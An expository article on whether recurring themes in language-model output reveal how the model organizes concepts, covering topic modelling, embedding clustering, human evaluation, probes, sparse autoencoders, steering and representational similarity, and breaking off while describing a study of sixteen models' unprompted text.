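# When recurring themes in generated text count as evidence of how a language model organizes its knowledge

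## What a recurring theme is and what it might show

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). When one model writes a thousand texts, certain subjects, names, images and habits of style recur. A recurrence counts as a theme when it happens more often than expected from a stated comparison, such as stories that people wrote to the same instructions. Researchers have good tools for finding themes in large collections of text, some of them older than language models, but it is harder to determine whether the themes also describe the inside of the model that wrote the text.

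Suppose a researcher asks a model to "write a short story" a thousand times. A clockmaker appears in 140 of the stories, compared with 3 in a thousand stories by human writers. In most of the 140, the clockmaker mends a watch for someone in mourning. A clustering program puts these stories in one group, which the researcher labels "time and loss". The researcher and the program have examined only text, so they haven't shown that the model stores clocks and grief together as a single concept that shapes what it writes, though that may be true.

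### Hidden states and layers

Inside the model, each token first becomes a vector, a list of numbers that in large models runs to thousands of entries. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vectors at that position and earlier ones, and adds it to the vector. The vector at a given layer and token position is called a hidden state, or activation. The word "watch" in a story therefore has one hidden state per layer, and these differ from those of "watch" in a sentence about television because the earlier words affect them. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure picks one token and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats.

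Internal organization means how a model's hidden states group, separate and relate concepts, and how the model's computation uses those relations. Output-only analysis is the general name for methods that use only a model's text. These methods have access to the token sampled at each step, but not to the vectors the model computed to produce it.

### Topic models

A topic model describes each document as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a probability distribution over words. The classic version is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA). Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003), in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, define it through an imaginary procedure for writing a document. First draw the document's topic proportions, θ, from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of proportions that add up to one. Then, for each word, draw a topic z according to those proportions, and draw the word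 w from that topic's word distribution. The probability of a word is a weighted sum over all the topics:

p(w | θ) = Σ p(w | z) × p(z | θ)

Suppose a "workshop" topic gives the word "clock" a probability of 0.04 and a "mourning" topic gives it 0.001. In a story that is 70% workshop and 30% mourning, each word then has a probability of 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.001 = 0.0283 of being "clock", or about one in 35.

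This procedure isn't meant to describe how documents are really written. To fit the model, an algorithm works backwards from the documents, searching for topics and proportions that make the observed words probable. Words that often appear in the same documents end up prominent in the same topic. The analyst chooses the number of topics in advance and gets a list of topics, which people usually interpret by reading the ten or so most probable words in each, and a set of proportions for each document. The model ignores word order, so it treats "the son buried the clockmaker" and "the clockmaker buried the son" as the same document. In a footnote, Blei and colleagues say they use the word "topics" to exploit intuitions about text but "make no epistemological claims regarding these latent variables" beyond their use in representing probability distributions on sets of words. Anyone who reads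 topics as a language model's concepts is making a claim that Blei and colleagues declined to make even about the corpus.

### Embedding clustering

The newer approach brings in a second neural network, an embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector so that texts of similar meaning receive nearby vectors. Grootendorst (2022), in *BERTopic*, combines the usual steps in one tool:

1. Embed. The embedding model converts each document into a vector.
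2. Reduce. An algorithm called UMAP compresses the vectors to fewer dimensions. In very high-dimensional spaces the nearest point and the farthest point lie at almost the same distance, which leaves a clustering algorithm little to work with.
3. Cluster. A second algorithm, HDBSCAN, looks for dense regions of points and sets stragglers aside as outliers.
4. Label. The tool joins all documents in a cluster into one long text and ranks words by how typical they are of it.

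The ranking in the last step gives word t in cluster c the weight

W = tf(t, c) × log(1 + A / tf(t))

where tf(t, c) is the word's count in the cluster, tf(t) its count across all clusters and A the average number of words per cluster. Say A is 10,000. If "clock" occurs 80 times in the cluster and 100 times overall, its weight is about 369. If "the" occurs 600 times in the cluster and 30,000 times overall, its weight is about 173. A person, or a language model, then turns the top words into a phrase such as "time and loss".

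BERTopic assumes that each document has one topic, which Grootendorst lists among its weaknesses. It therefore counts a story about a clockmaker, a flood and a wedding under only one of those subjects.

The embedding model matters more for the question of internal organization. It is normally a separately trained network, not the one that wrote the stories. When two stories land close together, they are close in the embedding model's space, and they would land in the same places if a person had written the same text. The resulting map therefore reflects the embedding model and the text, and the writing model affects it only through that text.

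### What the groups owe to the analyst

LDA returns 25 topics from any corpus if the user sets the number of topics to 25. K-means, which assigns every point to the nearest of k centers, likewise returns as many clusters as the user requests. *Clustering strategy and method selection* (Hennig, 2015) points out that k-means gives little weight to whether gaps separate the clusters. HDBSCAN can leave points out of every cluster, but BERTopic runs it on vectors that an earlier step has reshaped, and that step can create clumps that weren't in the original vectors.

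The clearest demonstrations involve t-SNE, a technique that turns high-dimensional data into a two-dimensional picture. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) drew 500 random points from a single 100-dimensional cloud with no groups in it. t-SNE has a parameter called perplexity, which is roughly a guess at how many close neighbors each point has. The picture showed dramatic clusters at a perplexity of 2, but the points spread out almost evenly at 30.

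Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) prove in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that t-SNE can make weakly separated clusters look well separated. They measure separation with the silhouette score, which compares a point's average distance to its own cluster with its average distance to the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means wide separation and a score near 0 means hardly any. For any clustered dataset, they show that another exists with exactly the same t-SNE pictures and a silhouette score that is an arbitrarily small fraction of the first one's. This is possible because adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves the t-SNE output unchanged, so a large constant can make all the points almost equally far apart while the picture still shows distinct clusters. They constructed such a counterpart to a real dataset of 2,638 cells. The counterpart keeps the ranking of near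 and far neighbors, so the picture reflects some real structure, but the picture does not show how strong the grouping is. The proof does not cover UMAP, the method in BERTopic, although they cite earlier tests on genomic data in which both techniques distorted neighborhoods and clusters.

Clustering can still be useful. Hennig distinguishes "realist" aims, where the analyst hopes to discover groups that exist in the world, from "constructive" aims, where the analyst wants a convenient division, as a company does when it segments a market. Sorting a thousand stories into ten piles so that someone can read a few from each is a constructive aim, and almost any reasonable clustering will do. Someone who concludes that the piles match the model's own concepts has a realist aim. Hennig warns that data alone cannot answer realist questions, because researchers must first decide what would count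 as a real group and how it should show up in the data.

Several ordinary choices then move the boundaries between groups, most obviously the number of groups. Clocks and grief may share a topic when there are 10 topics but fall into separate ones when there are 50. In that case, the finding that "the model groups clocks with grief" depends on the choice of 10 topics. Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, advise choosing the number to suit the research goal, perhaps 10 to 25 topics for an overview of a corpus and more for a narrowly defined theme. Varying the number and checking which groupings persist is sounder. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026), a study of whether text-based groupings track differences in employment dynamics, repeats its analysis at seven cluster counts between 2 and 10 and recomputes a chance baseline each time from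 random groups of matching sizes. The groupings beat chance at every count, but the ranking of the three methods that learn from the study's own corpus changes from one count to the next.

Even with every setting fixed, the random starting point can change the groupings. *TriTopic* (2026) reports an adjusted Rand index of only about 0.72 between runs of standard implementations, where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance agreement. The paper proposes a competing method, so other estimates may be more favorable to the standard implementations.

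Swapping the embedding model has effects that summary scores can hide. Grootendorst ran BERTopic with four embedding models and found similar average scores for topic quality on two news collections. On Donald Trump's tweets, three of the four scored between 0.051 and 0.066, while the fourth, Doc2Vec, fell to −0.088. Even when scores are similar, two embedding models can produce equally tidy topics from quite different sets of documents. Embeddings can also pick up something shallower than meaning. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025) describes an attempt to cluster a corpus about health care policy by argument, first with HDBSCAN and then with BERTopic. The clusters formed around keywords and named entities instead. In fiction, such a cluster might form because one character name recurs, whatever the stories are about.

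Someone then has to name the group. In *ProxAnn*, Hoyle, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2025) showed annotators the top words and sample documents of a topic, asked for a label, and then asked how well further documents fitted that label. One topic from a collection of US bills had the top words "act", "consumer", "credit", "employee" and "card". Its labels included "Individual Protection Laws" and "Labor Laws and Protections", which overlap but differ in meaning. For clusters that the team built from known Wikipedia categories, annotators agreed strongly on which documents fitted (0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). For topics that the three tested methods found in the bills, agreement was only 0.31 to 0.37. A theme labeled "time and loss" might equally have been labeled "craftsmanship" or "kind strangers", and each label would suggest a different explanation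 of the model.

### Tests with human readers

For years developers judged topic models by how well they predicted unseen documents. In 2009 Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, in *Reading Tea Leaves*, tested whether people could make sense of the topics. In their word intrusion test, a participant sees a topic's five most probable words plus an intruder, a word improbable in that topic but probable in another, and has to pick the intruder. It is easy to spot among dog, cat, horse, pig, cow and apple, but when a topic is incoherent, people end up guessing. In a companion test, topic intrusion, the participant sees the title and opening of a document with four topics and has to pick the one the model did not assign to it.

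Chang and colleagues fitted three kinds of topic model, with 50, 100 and 150 topics, to *New York Times* and Wikipedia articles, and showed each item to eight online workers. The correlated topic model, a relative of LDA that allows for correlations between topics, generally predicted unseen text best, but its topics did worst with the human judges. Chang and colleagues suggest one possible reason, which is that its intruders often came from a closely related topic and were harder to spot. Still, across the experiment, better prediction tended to go with less interpretable topics. A statistical description can therefore fit text very well and still divide it in ways that no reader would recognize.

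Human tests cost money, so researchers turned to automated coherence scores. The standard one, normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI), is high when a topic's top words occur near each other in a reference corpus more often than their separate frequencies would predict. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, surveyed forty papers on neural topic models, all claiming better coherence, and found that none included a systematic human evaluation. They then compared LDA with two neural models, using at least fifteen crowdworkers per topic. One of the neural models, D-VAE, had clearly the best NPMI scores. People did somewhat better at spotting intruders in D-VAE's topics but gave higher direct ratings to LDA's. In simulated comparisons, even the best automated scores showed a significant difference where the human scores showed none about one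 time in five.

Later work has mostly added to the doubt. Prouteau and colleagues tested six methods on 16,917 philosophy of science articles, with philosophy students as annotators. Top2Vec, a clustering method, had the highest automated coherence but the lowest word intrusion accuracy, 69%. BERTopic had the second-lowest coherence and the highest accuracy, 90%. The margins of error are wide, and some methods happened to receive easier intruders, but BERTopic still ranked first when this was corrected for. In the *ProxAnn* experiments, NPMI had essentially no correlation with human judgments of how well a topic sorted documents, and two-decade-old LDA software did at least as well as the newer methods tested.

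Language models can replace the human judges in some of these tasks but not others. The larger models Hoyle and colleagues tested in 2025 were about as reliable as a randomly chosen crowdworker at judging whether a document fits a category. But in *Objectifying the Subjective* (2025), GPT-3.5-Turbo, an old model by then, gave the same coherence rating to a topic about logic and one about neural networks, although human readers found the second easier to interpret on every measure.

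Human judgment is not conclusive either. In the 2021 experiments, only 23% of participants found the intruder in an LDA topic that contained "bedroom", "bath", "taxes", "market" and "broker". Hoyle and colleagues explain that the topic nevertheless identifies a real kind of document, the newspaper's property listings. The test measures whether readers recognize a category, so a real pattern can fail it, and a group that everyone names immediately may seem clear because of how people categorize words. The test does not examine the hidden states of whatever wrote the text.

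### Methods that look inside

A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to predict a property from a model's hidden states. To look for mourning, a researcher collects passages with and without it, runs them through the language model, saves the hidden states h from one layer, and fits weights w and a constant b so that σ(w·h + b) is near 1 for mourning and near 0 otherwise. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training the probe does not change the language model. If the probe sorts new passages correctly, the hidden states contain the information in a form that a simple formula can extract. The model may or may not use that information, and the probe's score needs validity checks, such as a comparison with a probe trained on shuffled labels.

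Probes find only what someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without a list of properties. It is a network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant vector, the d's are the directions and the f's are their strengths, nearly all of which are zero for any one hidden state. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes using many features at once. Researchers then name each feature after reading the passages on which it is strongest. This gives the labeller the same latitude described above, but the material now comes from inside the model.

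In a causal intervention, researchers change a hidden state while the model is running and compare the output with and without the change. In steering, the most common form, they pick a direction v, perhaps from a probe or an SAE feature, and replace the hidden state h with h + αv. A positive α moves h along v, and a negative α moves it the opposite way. A large enough push in almost any direction will damage the prose, so the informative result is a specific change that someone predicted beforehand.

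Some work analyzes a model's next-token predictions rather than its finished text or hidden states. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Bayesian Inference to Uncover the Latent Themes of Large Language Models*, fit a neural topic model to these predictions, inferring at each step a set of topics from which the predictions can be reconstructed. The predictions include probabilities that sampling discards, so they contain more information than finished text. The topics scored better than those of existing topic models on coherence and diversity, and they helped select useful examples for prompts. However, the topics only summarize what the model predicts, and showing that the model computes with anything like them would still require an intervention.

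### Three claims about one theme

The clockmaker stories can support three different claims, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

A tendency claim is that a model, in a stated setting, often writes about something. In this example, the claim is that this version of the model, when asked for a short story with no further instructions, includes a clockmaker in about 14% of its stories, compared with 0.3% of stories by human writers. Text alone can establish this if the researcher has the exact prompt and sampling settings, a counting rule fixed in advance, a fair comparison and enough samples. With a thousand stories, the margin of error on the 14% is about two percentage points, so chance is a smaller concern than an unfair comparison. For example, the gap would mean little if the human stories came from a science fiction contest.

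An encoding claim is that a grouping can be read from the model's hidden states. For "time and loss", it would mean that the hidden states for passages about clocks have something in common with those for passages about mourning that the hidden states for passages about carpentry lack. Evidence for this has to come from the hidden states and not the story counts, because the model might represent clocks and grief separately and still write about them together, as many stories in its training data did. One could train a probe to tell clock passages from passages about other crafts and then apply it to scenes of mourning that contain no clocks. The test passages must be new and must not share telltale words with the training passages, or the probe may be responding to vocabulary.

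A use claim is the claim that the model's computation relies on the grouping, so that changing the grouping changes behavior in the predicted way. If the model uses "time and loss" as a group, then subtracting the shared direction while the model writes should make both clockmakers and bereavements rarer, leave carpenters and weddings about as common as before, and keep the prose fluent. Subtracting a random direction of the same size should not have that effect. If clockmakers disappear but bereavements remain, the direction matters for clocks, but the grouping has failed the test.

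When a model keeps writing about clockmakers in response to a neutral prompt, something in its computation makes them likely, because the model computes every token from its hidden states. But the recurrence doesn't show that the model groups concepts the way the clustering program did, or that the researcher's label describes what the model represents. A grouping can also be present in the hidden states and rarely appear in the text.

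### Other sources of a theme

Before treating a theme as a sign of how a model groups concepts, a researcher has several other sources to rule out.

- The prompt may ask for more than it seems to. "Write a short story" calls up the conventions of a genre, and an example or a system instruction can plant an image outright.
- Sampling settings can inflate a mild preference. If a model gives "clockmaker" a probability of 30% at some point and three alternatives 25%, 25% and 20%, ordinary sampling picks the clockmaker three times in ten. A setting that always takes the most probable token picks it every time.
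- Frequency in the training corpus may be enough. A model that has seen a great many stories about clockmakers will write about them, with no special link between clocks and anything else.
- Post-training, the stage after next-word prediction in which developers fine-tune a model on examples or reward preferred answers, can favor a subject or a style. If raters like bittersweet endings, mourners may multiply although the underlying concepts have hardly moved.
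- Conversational feedback lets a theme grow out of itself, because each reply becomes part of the next prompt. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), long exchanges between models settled into a small number of embedding clusters and often stayed there for long stretches. Some clusters came back in independent runs. Others belonged to a single run, which points to the path that conversation took more than to a fixed trait of the model.
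- The measuring tools contribute a share through the number of topics, the embedding model, the random seed and the label. A theme that disappears when the analyst changes one of these was never firm enough to support even a tendency claim.

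## Why the same output can come from different internal structures

A theme can recur across different prompts, random seeds and clustering methods without showing what inside the model produces it. Psychologists had this problem long before language models existed, because they had to study memory mainly through what people said or wrote.

### Clusters in human recall

In a 1953 experiment, the psychologist Weston Bousfield gave people a shuffled list of 60 words, 15 each from four categories: animals, personal names, professions and vegetables. They then recalled as many as they could, in any order. Words from the same category tended to come out together. If the order of recall were random, the second word would share the first word's category about 24% of the time, since 14 of the remaining 59 words belong to it. Mori (1975), in *Processes Underlying Clustering in Free Recall*, describes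 a long line of later studies showing that clustering depends on many variables.

Psychologists inferred from the order in which people recalled words that people organize what they remember. Cedrus' *The Occurrence of Clustering in the Recall of Randomly Arranged Associates*, a guide to repeating the experiment, presents it as classic evidence that learners actively look for ways to make information memorable. Bousfield's own explanation was that each word has a certain strength in memory and that recalling one word gives related words a boost. This explanation combines stored relations between words with a process that happens during recall, and the clusters alone don't show how much each contributes.

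This question also came up in a dispute over a simpler task. In *Optimal Foraging in Semantic Memory*, Hills, Jones and Todd (2012) asked 141 students to type as many animals as they could in three minutes. The students named 36.8 on average, often in bursts, such as several pets followed by several African animals. Hills and colleagues compared them to an animal that feeds on berries from scattered bushes and must decide when to leave one bush for another. According to the marginal value theorem from ecology, the best time to leave is when the rate of finding food at the current bush falls to the average rate for the whole environment, including travel time. An average of 36.8 animals in 180 seconds is one every 4.9 seconds, so a student following the theorem would move on from pets once the next pet would take longer than that.

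The students' timings fit the theorem's rule. The first animal of a new cluster took longer than a student's average gap between answers, and the second took much less. Just before a switch, the gap was statistically indistinguishable from the average for 132 of the 141 students. Students who departed further from the rule named fewer animals. Hills and colleagues then modeled the search using BEAGLE, a program that gives each word a vector based on the words that appear near it. They ran BEAGLE on 400 million words of Wikipedia. The best model of the search had two stages. It chose animals similar to the previous one until none was similar enough, then switched to choosing by how common each animal's name is. A model that always used similarity to the previous animal did worse.

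*Random Walks on Semantic Networks Can Resemble Optimal Foraging* (Abbott, Austerweil and Griffiths, 2015) describes a simulation that produces the same pattern without any decision to switch. It uses a network of 5,018 words, each linked to the words people give when asked what it brings to mind. A random walk starts at "animal" and follows a random link at each step, and the simulation records each animal the first time the walk reaches it. If the walk goes dog, cat, dog, mouse, the gap between "cat" and "mouse" is two steps.

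Abbott and colleagues ran 141 walks for each of four versions of this model. In every version, the first animal in a cluster took a long time to reach and the second came quickly, and the gap before a switch was close to average in at least 138 of the walks. Walks that departed further from the theorem's rule also found fewer animals. The model has no rule for when to leave a cluster. A walk stays among pets for a while because pets link mostly to one another, and it eventually follows a link out. A simpler version that used only the animals' cluster memberships gave the same result. A random walk over BEAGLE's vectors did not, apparently because the animal clusters are less distinct in those vectors.

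In their 2015 reply, *Hidden Processes in Structural Representations*, Jones, Hills and Todd objected to the network because word associations are themselves records of people retrieving words from memory. How often people answer "cat" to "dog" is bound to help predict how often "cat" follows "dog" in a list of animals, because both tasks involve retrieval. The network may therefore already contain the complexity that the random walk seems to do without. Jones and colleagues call this a Turk problem, after the eighteenth-century chess-playing "automaton" with a man inside. In the extreme case, one could build the network from the animal lists themselves and predict them perfectly while explaining nothing. They suggest that a fairer test would be to build two different representations from the same text and try both search processes on each.

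The objection weakens that network as a model of memory, but it doesn't rule out random walks. *Simple Search Algorithms on Semantic Networks Learned from Language Use* (2016) reports that a random walk can also reproduce the human pattern on networks learned from text. Avery and Jones later described the debate as very active and still troubled by confounds. The word-association tests that researchers now give language models call for the same kind of caution, because the answers reflect how a model retrieves words as well as how it represents them.

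### Anderson's argument and the replies

Abbott and colleagues linked their result to an older debate, over whether mental images are more like pictures or more like sets of statements. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, took up that debate. In work from the same year, Anderson argued that behavior cannot settle it, because behavior only ever tests a representation together with a process that operates on it. The argument rests on a recipe for building a rival to any theory:

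1. Start with a theory that has picture-like representations and a process, such as rotating a picture.
2. Choose another format that can hold the same information without loss, such as a list of statements about where each part lies.
3. Give the rival theory a process that turns the list back into a picture, rotates it, and turns the result into a new list.

The two theories then predict the same answers to every question. Response times may not distinguish them either, since a defender of the rival theory can assume that translation is fast.

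Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that Anderson's theorem did not support the conclusions, and listed five fallacies in the argument. Zenon Pylyshyn, a leading critic of picture-like accounts, also objected, and Anderson answered both in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979). The rival theory built by the recipe works only by running the original theory inside it. Because the rival is more complicated and gives no independent reason for the results, a scientist can reasonably prefer the original.

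The argument is also weaker when other evidence constrains either the representation or the process that searches it. If psychologists learned that memory search is a random walk, the students' timings would count against BEAGLE's vectors and in favor of a representation with tighter clusters. Anderson accepted that physiological evidence might settle questions that behavioral evidence could not. Researchers who study neural networks can get internal evidence much more easily, because they can record every hidden state.

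### The same ambiguity in a two-layer network

A very small neural network shows how hidden states can differ while outputs stay the same. It takes two numbers, multiplies them by a first matrix to get a hidden vector, and multiplies that by a second matrix to get the output. Let the input (1, 0) stand for "clock" and (0, 1) for "grief". In the first network both matrices are the identity matrix, which changes nothing. In the second network the first layer is A and the second is its inverse:

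A = [[1, 1], [0, 0.1]]

A⁻¹ = [[1, −10], [0, 10]]

| Input | Hidden vector, identity network | Hidden vector, A network | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| clock (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| grief (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0.1) | (0, 1) |

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The two hidden vectors have a cosine similarity of 0 in the identity network and 1 / √1.01, or about 0.995, in the A network. Anyone who clustered the hidden vectors by direction would conclude that the A network represents clocks and grief as almost the same thing and that the identity network keeps them separate. Yet the two networks give the same output for every possible input, because A⁻¹ undoes A exactly, so collecting more outputs would never reveal the difference.

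A linear probe would not reveal the difference between the two networks either. It can detect grief perfectly in both, by multiplying the second hidden coordinate by 10 in the A network and by reading that coordinate unchanged in the identity network. A probe can therefore correctly show that both networks encode grief, even though clocks and grief lie close together in only one of them.

Whether the two networks have the same internal structure depends on which differences count. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys the choices. Some researchers treat two representations as equivalent if any invertible linear transformation turns one into the other, since the next layer can undo it. The two networks match by that standard. Other researchers object that training doesn't treat such versions alike, and prefer to disregard only changes that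 preserve distances and angles, such as rotations and reflections. They would count the two networks as different.

### When function and representation come apart

If a linear network has layers W₁ and W₂, replacing them with QW₁ and W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged for any invertible matrix Q. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) describes the complete set of optimal solutions for two-layer linear networks. Some of these solutions leave the hidden vectors almost arbitrary. In a task that linked items to their places in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues chose a solution whose hidden vectors formed the shape of an elephant when plotted, yet its outputs were still optimal. Other solutions keep the hidden vectors and the second layer's weights as small as possible overall, and these always gave more similar hidden vectors to items closer together in the hierarchy.

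Nonlinear networks can also produce the same outputs from different internal structures. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognize handwritten digits, then altered it so that its hidden activations for 1,024 images resembled a picture of two elephants. The network still assigned every training image to the same class as before. Braun and colleagues also made changes that preserve the outputs exactly, such as adding neurons that respond to the input but have outgoing weights of zero. A probe could read information from these neurons even though they don't affect the output, so a claim that the network encodes the information would be true, but a claim that it uses this encoding would be false.

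Networks with the same hidden vectors can also produce different outputs. Replacing only the identity network's second layer with a matrix that swaps the two coordinates leaves the hidden vectors unchanged, but the network now outputs "grief" for the input "clock". Similarly, two language models could share most of their hidden structure but write about different things because their later layers differ.

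This seems to conflict with a result from Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, who prove that similar representations guarantee similar function. The two results use "function" differently. Braun and colleagues mean the outputs a network actually produces. Almudévar and Ortega mean what a suitable final stage could produce from the hidden states. They call two representations Z₁ and Z₂ functionally similar for a task Y if neither has information about Y that the other lacks:

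I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) = I(Z₁; Y | Z₂) = 0

Here I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) is the information Z₂ adds about Y beyond what Z₁ provides. The two are representationally similar if the same holds with the whole input X in place of Y. When the input completely determines the task's answer, any information a representation contains about the answer is also information about the input. Two representations with the same information about X must then have the same information about Y. If only simple final stages are available, such as linear ones, the guarantee also requires that a permitted map convert each representation into the other without loss, and that composing two permitted maps give another permitted map.

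Networks with different internal structures can produce the same output because a task may need only part of the input. Suppose two networks sort stories into sad and cheerful in the same way, but one also retains the characters' names and the other retains the setting. Both retain everything needed for the sorting, but nobody could reconstruct either network's representation from the other's.

Almudévar and Ortega tested this with 12,459 comparisons between layers of 58 image-recognition models. For each pair of layers, they trained a small connecting layer that fed one model's hidden states into the other's final stage, then measured how much accuracy was preserved. As representational similarity approached its maximum, the probability of keeping more than 95% of the accuracy approached 1. But accuracy was also often preserved when representational similarity was low. The experiments included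 no language models and no transformers, the type of network behind most language models, so it remains unknown how often representational and functional similarity differ in language models.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that networks trained in the ordinary way develop sensible internal structure. It compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its color, so the picture shows the network's entire output. Each hidden neuron's response can also be drawn as a picture.

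One network that produces an image of a skull came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by repeatedly picking favorites from a screen of 15, while the site randomly changed the networks between generations. Kumar and colleagues gave a second network the same layout, started it with random weights, and trained it to reproduce the skull by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce error.

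In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the two halves do not look symmetric until the output layer, after 12 layers of irregular patchwork. Changing single weights could open the mouth or make the skull wink in the evolved network, but only distorted the image in the trained one.

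Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of structure a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network splits one concept into disconnected pieces, and entangled because behaviors that should be independent interfere with one another. They hypothesize that conventional training toward a fixed goal tends to produce such structure, perhaps in large language models too.

The trained network may be orderly in some other set of coordinates, just as A hides a simple identity map. Kumar and colleagues checked one alternative set, the directions along which the activations vary most, and also changed weights in random combinations. The disorder remained, which makes a hidden order less likely, though these checks can't cover every way of redescribing the network.

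The evidence about language models is weaker. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but in all three trials it got the total wrong for the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. Kumar and colleagues take this as clear evidence of separate counting procedures. However, they are also inferring internal structure from outputs, and a single counting procedure that received worse information about animals could make the same mistake. GPT-4 answers correctly, which they acknowledge could mean either that the procedures merged or that the separate ones now cover more cases. They also cite better evidence from studies of models' internal computations. These studies found that a model trained on Othello moves, and language models doing arithmetic, relied on many narrow rules where a general one would have sufficed.

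### What narrows the possibilities

Limited capacity rules out some structures. If a linear network's hidden layer has only as many dimensions as the task needs, the equations of Braun and colleagues imply that it carries no irrelevant information. But the two small networks above have only two hidden dimensions each and still group clocks and grief differently, so a narrow layer does not determine the grouping. The stages that follow a layer also limit its structure. In a typical language model, little more than a linear step separates the last hidden state from the scores for each token, so that state must already hold the relevant information in a form a linear step can use. Early layers are less constrained because many layers follow them.

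Noise can reveal more about a network's internal structure when it is added to the weights instead of the input. Changing the input from (1, 0) to (1, 0.05) has the same effect on both small networks, since they compute the same function. But raising the lower left entry of the first layer's weights from 0 to 0.05 affects them differently. For the input "clock", the identity network then returns (1, 0.05), which is still clearly "clock", while the A network returns (0.5, 0.5), a tie between "clock" and "grief".

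Braun and colleagues prove a general version of this. With noise of suitable size in the weights, the expected error grows with the sum of the squared entries of the second layer's weights and of the hidden vectors for the training inputs. That sum is 4 for the identity network and about 203 for the A network. Every solution with the smallest possible sum has the same similarities between hidden vectors, so the task determines how a linear network groups its inputs if the network is as robust as possible to noise in its weights. Training methods that favor small weights also favor such solutions. Braun and colleagues treat this preference as a bias of some kinds of training and warn against assuming it without a specific reason.

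The skull networks fit this only partly. Picbreeder's networks went through many rounds of random weight changes, which may have favored orderly internal structure. But Kumar and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which the same evolutionary method, aimed directly at a fixed target image, produced bloated networks. They suspect that searching without a fixed goal mattered more.

Testing new inputs can distinguish two networks that compute different functions but have agreed on every input tried so far. For example, a network that has memorized the sums of two-digit numbers can match one that adds digit by digit until someone tries three-digit numbers. Klabunde and colleagues note that inputs unlike the training data tend to amplify such differences. But new inputs can't distinguish the identity network from the A network, because their outputs agree on every input. Braun and colleagues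 likewise prove that, in two-layer linear networks, good performance on new data does not determine the hidden representation.

Further training can distinguish the two networks. Suppose a researcher freezes the first layer and trains the second to give a different answer to "clock". One step of gradient descent changes the answer to "grief" in proportion to the dot product of the two hidden vectors. In the identity network the dot product is 0, so the answer to "grief" does not change. In the A network it is 1, so the answer to "grief" changes exactly as much as the answer to "clock". Similarly, if fine-tuning a language model on facts about clocks changed its writing about mourning but not about carpentry, that would be some evidence of a shared representation. It would not be conclusive, because the training texts might mention loss, and ordinary fine-tuning can alter every layer.

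Changing the hidden state directly exposes the difference. If 0.1 is added to the second hidden coordinate while each network processes "clock", the identity network returns (1, 0.1), while the A network returns (0, 1), its answer for "grief". *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes fractured entangled representations as a gap between representations that look equivalent in ordinary observation and those that also respond alike to interventions.

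## What sixteen models write when given no topic

Most studies of generated text give the model a task, such as writing a story, and the task determines much of the subject matter. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, removed as much of the task as they could and recorded what sixteen models wrote. Their evidence is all text, so it can't distinguish models that differ only internally, like the two small networks above. But with 256,000 samples and several checks, the study is a good test of how much output alone can establish.

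### How Kwon and Zou collected the text

The researchers wrote 36 opening phrases that name no subject, six in each of six styles. The styles were conversational openers ("Actually,"), invitations to reason ("Let's think step by step."), statements ("I want to talk about something."), questions ("Shall we explore something?"), academic openings ("This study analyzes") and punctuation alone.

The models were all released in 2024 and 2025 and came from four families: OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, and DeepSeek. Kwon and Zou chose models that anyone can download and run, so that no hidden instructions from a provider could influence the text. Each model wrote 16,000 samples of up to 4,096 tokens. Each sample started from a phrase picked at random, so each model wrote about 440 samples per phrase. The sampling procedure drew each token from the most probable candidates that together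 made up 90% of the probability, so very unlikely continuations are missing.

Kwon and Zou counted a sample as degenerate if a phrase of at least ten characters occurred five or more times in a row and the repetition filled at least 5% of the text. They found this in 6.8% of samples, ranging from 1.9% for DeepSeek to 10.3% for Qwen, and cut each one off where the repetition began.

GPT-OSS-120B, the larger of the two GPT-OSS models, then gave every text a broad category and a subcategory, without a fixed list to choose from. Kwon and Zou dropped the 3.8% of samples for which it returned "unknown" or failed. Separately, they embedded the texts with a Qwen model and mapped them with UMAP.

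### Code, fiction, scripture and exam questions

Programming made up 27.1% of GPT-OSS's samples and mathematics another 24.6%. Llama wrote the least about these two subjects and more about literature (9.1%), psychology (7.6%) and philosophy (6.7%). DeepSeek wrote about religion more often than the other families. Qwen's part of the map has a distinct cluster of multiple-choice exam questions.

| Family | Models | Programming and mathematics | Religion | Programming samples rated advanced or expert |
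|---|---|---|---|---|
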